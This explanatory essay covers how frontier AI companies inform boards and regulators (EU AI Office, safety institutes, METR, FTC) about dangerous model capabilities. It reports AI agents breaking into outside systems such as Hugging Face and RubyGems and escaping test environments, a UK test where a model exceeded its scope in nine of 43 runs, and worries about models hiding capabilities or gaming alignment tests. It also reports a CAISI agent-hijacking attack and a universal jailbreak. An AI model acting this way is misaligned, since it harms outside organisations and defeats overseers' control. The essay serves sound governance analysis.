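OpenAI's board set up its safety committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The company said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety.

The committee's authority became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states and could have gone to court to block the change. In return for their agreement not to, OpenAI gave them several undertakings:

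- The committee belongs to the Foundation, and can require safety measures up to and including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair does not sit on the operating company's board, but attends that board's meetings as an observer and receives its information.
- On questions of safety and security, the operating company's directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
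- The Foundation appoints the operating company's directors and can remove them.

These terms are stronger than anything in OpenAI's own framework, because two public officials can complain if the company ignores them. The committee can also halt a release directly, which Anthropic's trustees cannot. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the operating company's board when the arrangement began, so they were largely supervising themselves. The terms also focus on releases, and a power to halt releases might not have covered the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face hack.

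### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two criteria concern the board: whether a committee of directors oversees risk, and whether the company has a further oversight body outside the board. The table adds three criteria that affect what a board is likely to hear. Naver is a South Korean internet company.

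| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 90% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risk | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% |

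Nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on having a board committee. Anthropic scored 25% because its directors approved the policy and received reports, but had no dedicated committee. This score is for the policy before version 3.

A company can score highly for its board's powers even if the board is poorly informed. Naver earned 90% for those powers because its board, or a risk management committee, makes the final decisions, but it scored 10% for reporting risks to senior managers and the board. On paper, nobody has a clear duty to tell Naver's directors about the dangers they decide on. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75% for reporting, but OpenAI earned its marks largely for reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is not part of the board.

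The scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's internal practices may be stronger or weaker than its public commitments suggest.

### What OpenAI's directors did not know

The best-known evidence of an uninformed board comes from Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman. In May 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

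OpenAI rejected her account of why the board had acted. Its new chair, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that concerns about product safety did not drive the decision to dismiss Altman. Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

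The point about ChatGPT is fair, since the launch crossed no declared red line and OpenAI had no safety framework at the time. But OpenAI did not say that the directors had known about the launch, which is the central issue, and it did not publish the full WilmerHale report.

Another episode is more relevant to red lines. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that Altman told the board a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and that a director learned of this when an employee mentioned it in passing after a long board meeting.

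These accounts come largely from people on one side of a bitter dispute, and they concern a single company several years ago. But they fit the pattern at Blue Bell and Boeing, where managers knew the bad news and decided what the board would hear. At all three companies, the directors depended on information from the people they were supposed to supervise.

### Would directors act on the news?

Few directors could judge for themselves whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon. loops lists Anthropic's outside directors as Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Yasmin Razavi, an investor. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the Trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

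If directors lack expertise, however, the company should send them better information rather than leave them out. They don't need to repeat the tests, only to know that staff cannot rule out a crossing, what managers propose to do, and who inside the company disagrees. They can hire advisers to examine the rest, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with care. A company can also find a specialist to lead its committee, as OpenAI did with Kolter.

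A conflict of interest is harder to fix. Directors answer to a company that earns money by releasing models, and many of them own its shares. The conflict is sharpest over automated research. Anthropic treats an AI that could replace its research staff as a threshold for severe risk. Yet according to Mowshowitz, the company uses its share prospectus to present AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan, and to warn that it will lose to its rivals without it. Directors notified that a model had crossed this threshold would learn both that the danger had arrived and that the business plan was working.

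Directors can still make a bad decision after learning that a red line has been crossed. Delaware courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by a board without conflicts of interest, as long as the company stays within the law. A board that reads the evidence and votes to go ahead has probably met its oversight duty. Telling the board ensures that someone with authority makes a decision on the record, but it gives the people who bear the risk no say in that decision.

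Founders' control weakens the board further. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Directors at these companies can still ask questions and put their objections in the minutes, but a founder who disagrees can replace them. At Anthropic, the Trust's right to choose most of the board offers some protection, limited by whatever power the founders and employees have to overrule the Trust. OpenAI has no controlling founder, but the events of 2023 showed how much power a chief executive can have without holding a majority of the votes.

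### Committees, auditors and independent directors

Most proposed remedies draw on the three-lines-of-defence model, which banks and other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people who create and manage the risk, which at an AI company means the research and product teams. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who set standards and challenge the first. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether the other two are doing their jobs. They report directly to the board, so a manager cannot edit or withhold their findings.

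Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), and later argued that frontier developers need an internal audit function to give their boards an accurate picture of risk. Few have one. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, but the researchers could not tell whether its auditors examined AI risks or only checked that staff had followed procedures.

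Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an example of the risk in combining first- and second-line work. The officer approves deployment decisions (first line) and oversees compliance with the policy (second line), then helps tell the board what happened. Anthropic does let staff report breaches anonymously and take complaints about the officer to directors.

Some evidence from banking suggests that these arrangements help. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli gave large American bank holding companies higher scores for having a senior, well-paid chief risk officer and an active, experienced board risk committee. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. The study doesn't prove that the structure caused these results, because cautious banks may be more likely to hire powerful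 risk officers. Banks also have decades of data on loan losses, whereas AI companies are still arguing about how to measure their thresholds.

Adding independent directors has less support. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos compared 296 financial firms in 30 countries, and reported in 2012 that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the same crisis, partly because they raised more capital. Doing so may have been prudent even though it cost shareholders money. Still, being independent doesn't help a director know what is happening inside the company. Toner was independent of OpenAI's management, and by her account she learned about ChatGPT from social media.

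Of the three remedies, an audit team that reports straight to the board looks the most valuable, because it gives directors a source of information that managers don't control. A risk committee comes next, since auditors need someone with the time and knowledge to read their reports. Independent directors make both work better but can do little without them. Skilled auditors will be hard to find, because most of the people best able to check a frontier model's tests work for the companies that build such models.

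### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies agreed to much of this programme. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI, bears the signatures of Trump and of leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its terms fill about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

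1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems or otherwise gaining access in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they have identified.

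The fourth layer would be a real change for most of the industry if companies carried it out. Directors would receive reports from several sources, so a single manager could no longer decide what they hear. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg emphasised when explaining the Accord that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, and he called the agreement a start.

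*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Mascellino and Deutscher, 2026) describes the committee's job as reviewing reports and seeing that problems are fixed. It mentions no duty to tell directors when a model crosses a particular line, and no deadline for doing so. A company could keep its word by briefing the committee every quarter, even if a model broke into a government website the day after one meeting and the committee didn't hear about it until the next.

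The Accord also states no consequences for a company that does nothing, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

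Delaware law may give the promise more force than intended. Once a board committee receives regular reports from auditors, its directors can no longer say that they didn't know, and shareholders can ask to inspect the minutes. If the committee then ignores a clear warning that the company is breaking the law, its directors risk the second kind of claim that Boeing's directors faced. That risk might lead a cautious lawyer to keep the committee's reports vague. But a board that signs a public document describing a reporting system, and then avoids receiving reports altogether, risks the claim that Blue Bell's directors faced.

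## Why tell the EU AI Office?

Directors who learn that a model has crossed a red line can vote to carry on and tell nobody outside the company. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can act without the company's agreement. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand a developer's documents, test the model, call for changes and fine a company that refuses.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the AI Office when they train a model above a certain scale, even if nothing has gone wrong, and when a model contributes to serious harm. Most of the red lines that developers set for themselves go beyond scale but stop short of serious harm, so a company can cross one without having to notify the Office immediately.

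### What the Office can do with the news

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) sets out the Office's main powers by article. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, using its own staff or independent experts it appoints, and ask for access to the model or its source code. Article 93 lets it ask a company to add safeguards, or to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it.

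The Act calls these last steps requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a company refuses access for an evaluation or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. An executive might leave awkward facts out of a voluntary briefing, but leaving them out of a reply to a formal request is itself an offence.

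These powers work less well in an emergency. Before evaluating a model, the Office has to consult the AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives. The Office can require extra safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has given it serious and substantiated grounds for concern. Its strongest sanction is to shut a model out of the EU market, which does not stop a company in California from training the model or using it internally.

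In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raises a related problem. A company threatened with a market restriction can say it has fixed the fault, or has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit wants regulators to spell out what they could require instead, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the problem.

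The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026. For example, some users of high-risk AI systems now have until 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to start assessing the effects on fundamental rights, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Notice that a model is large

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model meets the Act's condition for "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could do serious harm across the EU. A model meets the condition if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets it once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed would take about a month to do that many.

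The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of it becoming known that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the notice can fall due before training has finished. The notice must include the information that shows the model meets the condition. The developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it.

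This is the closest the Act comes to requiring notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the notice comes early. The Office learns from it which models to watch and which companies have heavier duties under the Act. But the notice contains little about danger, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. The research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the computing threshold by mid-2025, and a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the threshold triggers the same notice as one that barely exceeds it.

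### Reports of serious incidents

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents, document them, and report them to the Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies how many days count as undue delay, which the Act leaves open. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and find another way to show that it does.

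The Code sets a deadline for the initial report according to what the model's involvement led to:

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

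The company has to report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was a cause. Its initial report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the material showing the model's role. The company must also state what it has done or intends to do, and what it recommends the authorities do.

While the incident is unresolved, the company sends an updated report at least every four weeks. It adds a root cause analysis when available, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. It also adds related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. If the company doesn't yet know something on the list, it records the gap and reports anyway.

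Under a rule like that, OpenAI could not have used an unfinished investigation as a reason to delay telling Australia about the Medicare breach. Under the Code, a company reports the facts first and has longer to explain them.

The Commission has published a template to make these reports easier to file. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

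The deadlines start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so they don't make companies detect incidents sooner. Under the Code, companies should also look for incidents by checking police and media reports, social media and research papers, and by giving users and other companies a way to report them. These methods work well for harm that somebody has noticed, but they would probably not have revealed Anthropic's break-ins, because the first two victims the company contacted had not noticed them.

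### A limit exceeded without an incident

Suppose tests show that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the developer's safeguards are too weak to keep the risk within the limit the developer set. Nobody has misused the model, so there has been no serious incident and none of the deadlines in the table applies.

The Code still requires the company to stop developing, releasing or using the model until it has made the risk acceptable by its own criteria. The company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and then reassess the risk.

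METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows how a company might put this into practice. For each risk, the company defines tiers of capability and the protections each tier requires. In one sample tier, a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would secure the model's weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before giving outsiders access to its advanced hacking abilities, the company would check who they were. If the protections were adequate, the company could judge the risk acceptable and proceed.

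The Office learns about such a crossing through documents that the Code requires for other reasons. Each company must send the Office its framework, which includes estimates of when its models will reach higher tiers. By the time a model goes on the market, the company must also submit a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent an interim version and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith. If something such as a jump in capability or a near miss later undermines its reasoning, the company must update the report and send the new version within five business days of completing it.

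This works reasonably well as a notification rule for a model already on sale, but it leaves a gap before release. A company might discover an alarming capability in March, spend six months on safeguards and tell the Office in September, when the model launches. Health and security agencies could have used those six months to prepare. If the company shelved the model instead, it might never submit a report on it.

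### OpenAI, Anthropic and the first enforcement test

The Office gained its powers 12 days after OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had also reported the hack to the Office. Within weeks, the Commission first used the powers to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered how companies secure their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release.

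On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge of technology, said that the first round of requests covered, among other topics, security, including whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape.

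Fischer and Presta describe this as a finding that OpenAI's disclosure was insufficient, followed by an investigation. According to Constantin, however, the Office complained about the documents the companies had volunteered, not necessarily about OpenAI's original incident report. The "investigation" also seems to have consisted of questions at that stage. In November the Commission sent more questions. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

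By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the answers. Formal probes of the two companies could open that month, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Four months after gaining its powers, the Office had obliged two leading developers to answer questions they had not fully answered voluntarily, but it had not yet publicly required either to change anything.

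OpenAI did not report every incident. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim about the flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI also had not reported another case, in which its agents turned a German-language website into a makeshift message board.

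Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly and reports only its worst cases. Its article and Soares both describe the RubyGems report as required by the Act. The spokesperson's reported comments don't settle whether it was, and Euractiv concedes that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Earlier that month, the Commission had warned developers not to treat incident reporting as a box-ticking exercise.

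### Was the breach a "serious incident"?

Four of the five kinds of event the Code covers come from the Act. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The fifth kind, cybersecurity breaches, is not in that definition. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also include it, but they do not bind a court.

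On a plain reading, the Hugging Face hack fits the definition poorly. Fischer and Presta point out that it killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. They link to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare to support the argument that the definition would not cover the hack. But that analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), concludes that OpenAI did have to report it. Bastians and Herbosch are less confident that companies will have to report future incidents.

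Broad terms such as "indirectly" and "property" help the case for reporting. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, whose makers must also report serious incidents, counts indirect consequences too. A company might therefore have to report a hack because of what somebody did later with the stolen data or passwords. The term "property" would help if a court accepted that compromised servers had suffered serious harm. Exposing personal data could also qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But Fischer and Presta observe that most of the reported break-ins exposed no personal data.

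Legislators wrote one definition to cover both a faulty medical device or hiring tool and an agent that breaks into a company's network and leaves without doing much damage. The second case is worrying because of what the agent was able and willing to do, but the definition depends only on the result.

OpenAI and Anthropic both signed a Code that gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the uncertainty matters less for them than it seems. But the Code is voluntary, and a fine for failing to report would have to be based on Article 55, and so on the Act's own definition. The Hugging Face case is easy because OpenAI filed a report. The RubyGems case would be a much better test, because the company stayed silent and a court would have to decide whether it was allowed to.

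It is also unclear how far the duty covers harm outside the EU. The Act's definition doesn't specify where the harm must occur, yet the Commission asked the companies where their incidents had affected the EU. If the Medicare breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had until 17 August under the Code to report it to the AI Office, more than three weeks before the company wrote to anyone in Australia.

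### Models still in testing

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out during tests, and the lawyers cited by Constantin say the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the Office's reach. The Act does exclude research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". The definition of that phrase describes a trial someone deliberately runs outside the laboratory, whereas an agent that escapes from a simulation reaches the real world without anyone planning a test there.

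The Commission disagrees with the lawyers. It told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 partly supports this, because it refers to risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, anything a company later develops from the same training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether or not the company has released it.

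If a court accepted that view, a company could not escape its duties by calling a modified version of a released model an internal prototype. An entirely new model that has never been on sale would be harder to bring within the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, and that experts have reached no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply before a model is placed there. The Hugging Face hack may fall partly into each category. OpenAI blamed it mainly on an internal prototype, but its flagship model Sol also took part, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

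The Commission's reading better fits a law meant to prevent loss of control, because a model can escape before anyone sells it. But the exemption is in the Act itself, which the guidelines can't override. Legislators could remove the doubt by adopting GovAI's recommendation that reporting rules expressly cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

### Can the Office check what it receives?

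Stan reports that the unit that enforces these rules had 36 people when its powers took effect. A team that small could not repeat a search as large as Anthropic's review of its past tests. It would have to examine a sample or judge whether the company's method was sound. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the resources, technical expertise and political backing to act immediately.

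An open letter to EU leaders, organised by three civil society groups and joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, makes a similar point. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. It also calls on the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

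More staff would not solve everything. Martino Lena argues that the Office enforces the rules using definitions that companies partly write. A developer decides what "safe" means, which test result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and the Act doesn't require it to disclose that these were its own decisions. An inspector could confirm that a company followed its own framework without learning that a slightly stricter test would have put the model over the limit. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. Hungary has suggested placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

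A Commission spokesperson, asked in September whether the EU needed new safeguards, said that it already had "everything in place" to enforce the existing ones. That claim is more convincing about legal powers than about staffing.

After an incident, the Code requires the company to investigate and find the root cause itself. GovAI criticises the EU for not requiring an independent external investigation. Under Article 92, the Office could appoint outside experts to evaluate the model, including its risks and the company's compliance. But reconstructing how an agent got out also requires old logs and interviews with staff. Outsiders examined the Hugging Face hack only because OpenAI invited them. GovAI proposes requiring independent external investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying what data developers have to keep.

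GovAI's other main criticism is that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. The Office has to keep trade secrets confidential, but it could publish a summary without them. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its records. A confidential report to the Office would not have done so unless the Office had passed on a warning, which the reporting rules do not require.

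## Why tell an AI safety institute or the US Federal Trade Commission?

The EU AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, but it has few people to examine what it receives. In the UK and the US, legal power and technical skill belong to different bodies. An AI safety institute can test a frontier model and find faults in its safeguards, but it usually can't make the developer act on its advice. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel a company to hand over documents, question its executives and take it to court. But the FTC has little capacity to test models, and no standing channel for developers to report that a model has reached a capability threshold.

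### What the institutes receive

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute was renamed CAISI in June 2025. Neither institute is a regulator. No UK law requires a developer to hand over a model, and CAISI's access has also depended on agreements.

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the American institute in August 2024. The memoranda provide for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on testing and reducing risks. As the US government described them, they don't require the companies to tell the institute when a model has crossed a red line. An institute that tests every major model may find out anyway, but only if its own tests reveal the capability that crossed the line.

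How much an AI safety institute can find out depends on how much the company lets it see. When a model refuses a request from a tester with an ordinary customer's account, the tester can't tell whether the model is unable to answer or unwilling. For work on biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave the UK institute versions of its models that would not refuse, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the automated monitors that look for misuse. Few companies would show that much to an outsider they didn't trust to keep it confidential.

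A company can also decide to give an institute very little information or access, or to give it late. *Time* magazine reported in August 2025 that Google had given the UK institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model that March. Google had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024.

### What government testers found

The best-documented findings concern safeguards. In July 2025, CAISI discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Its testers could combine them with a method of hijacking AI agents to take over the computer an agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. At Anthropic, government testers found a universal jailbreak,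 a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of blocking only that technique.

OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts themselves in September 2025, so advice they rejected may be missing. Even so, the findings matter for red lines because a developer that says its model has reached a capability threshold normally adds that its safeguards are good enough, and the testers repeatedly found faults in that claim.

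In 2026 the UK institute came across a more serious problem than a weak filter in a hacking exercise it had set Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

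Anthropic blamed poor operational security, along with the motivated reasoning and recklessness that its models had also shown in the earlier break-ins. It had already described both habits in documents about earlier models. The institute added evidence of what those habits could lead to on the live internet, which is much harder for a company to treat as a curiosity.

But the institute was also involved in the incident. It had deliberately connected the exercise to the internet, which was then its standard practice for such tests but no longer is. In the break-ins Anthropic found in July, a misconfiguration had connected the models. Any body that runs dangerous models can cause an incident, so it too needs a rule about whom to tell. The institute published a report on 4 August and a separate investigation on 23 October, alongside Anthropic's.

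### What METR added to Anthropic's risk reports

METR, the evaluation group that also examined the Hugging Face hack, is a private nonprofit with no public authority. Even so, its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best example of how a technically able outsider can assess a company's own account of its risks. A safety institute with the same access could do similar work.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is very unlikely. The section includes a review of the argument written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

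Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed the section in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

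METR and Anthropic agreed on the level of risk but gave different reasons for it, and a government should plan differently depending on which reason is right. Good safeguards may still work when a company releases a stronger model, but if a model is safe only because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the government can't assume the next one will be safe too.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

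METR's work on automated research comes closer to a dispute about a red line. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. METR later updated the review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines the update described (METR, 2026).

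In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. A doubling in the pace of progress is one of the two tests in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so readers of the public version could not tell how close the company was to that threshold until an outsider with access to the private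 figures told them.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic had by then given METR better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff were receiving nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, plus company hardware and workspace. Anthropic kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported for a Japanese news site in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. A company that can't suppress a verdict but can remove the reasons for it still has considerable control over how persuasive the verdict is.

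Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to step aside from an audit, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The point about authority seems right insofar as a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave, but it also applies to the safety institutes, whose access is voluntary too.

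Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face hack, has a different worry, which is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and a model may have learned in training to do well on alignment tests. If that is right, a public institute's private verdict is also only an expert opinion. Other experts can't challenge that opinion without seeing the evidence, and a confidential notice doesn't let them see it.

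### From a broken promise to a deception case

The FTC doesn't need to settle any of these technical questions to bring a case. Its main authority over AI companies comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Act has no rule about capability thresholds, but the FTC can use it to hold a company to its own published rules. The argument runs as follows:

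1. A company publishes a promise, such as a commitment in its safety framework not to release a model above a certain threshold without particular safeguards.
2. It releases such a model without the safeguards and leaves the promise in place.
3. Customers who read the promise reasonably believe it, so they are wrong about what they are buying.
4. The mistake is likely to affect whether they buy or use the product. The FTC presumes this when a company makes a claim expressly, or when the claim concerns safety.

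The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer suffered harm.

Such a case can lead to a duty to report, as it did for Uber. In 2017 the company agreed to settle FTC charges that it had misrepresented how well it protected personal data. It then emerged that hackers had stolen more data in late 2016, while the FTC was investigating, and that Uber had concealed the theft for about a year. The FTC rewrote the settlement so that Uber could face penalties for failing to report certain future breaches to it. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the investigation. The FTC could impose a similar reporting duty on an AI developer in a settlement, but only after something had gone wrong.

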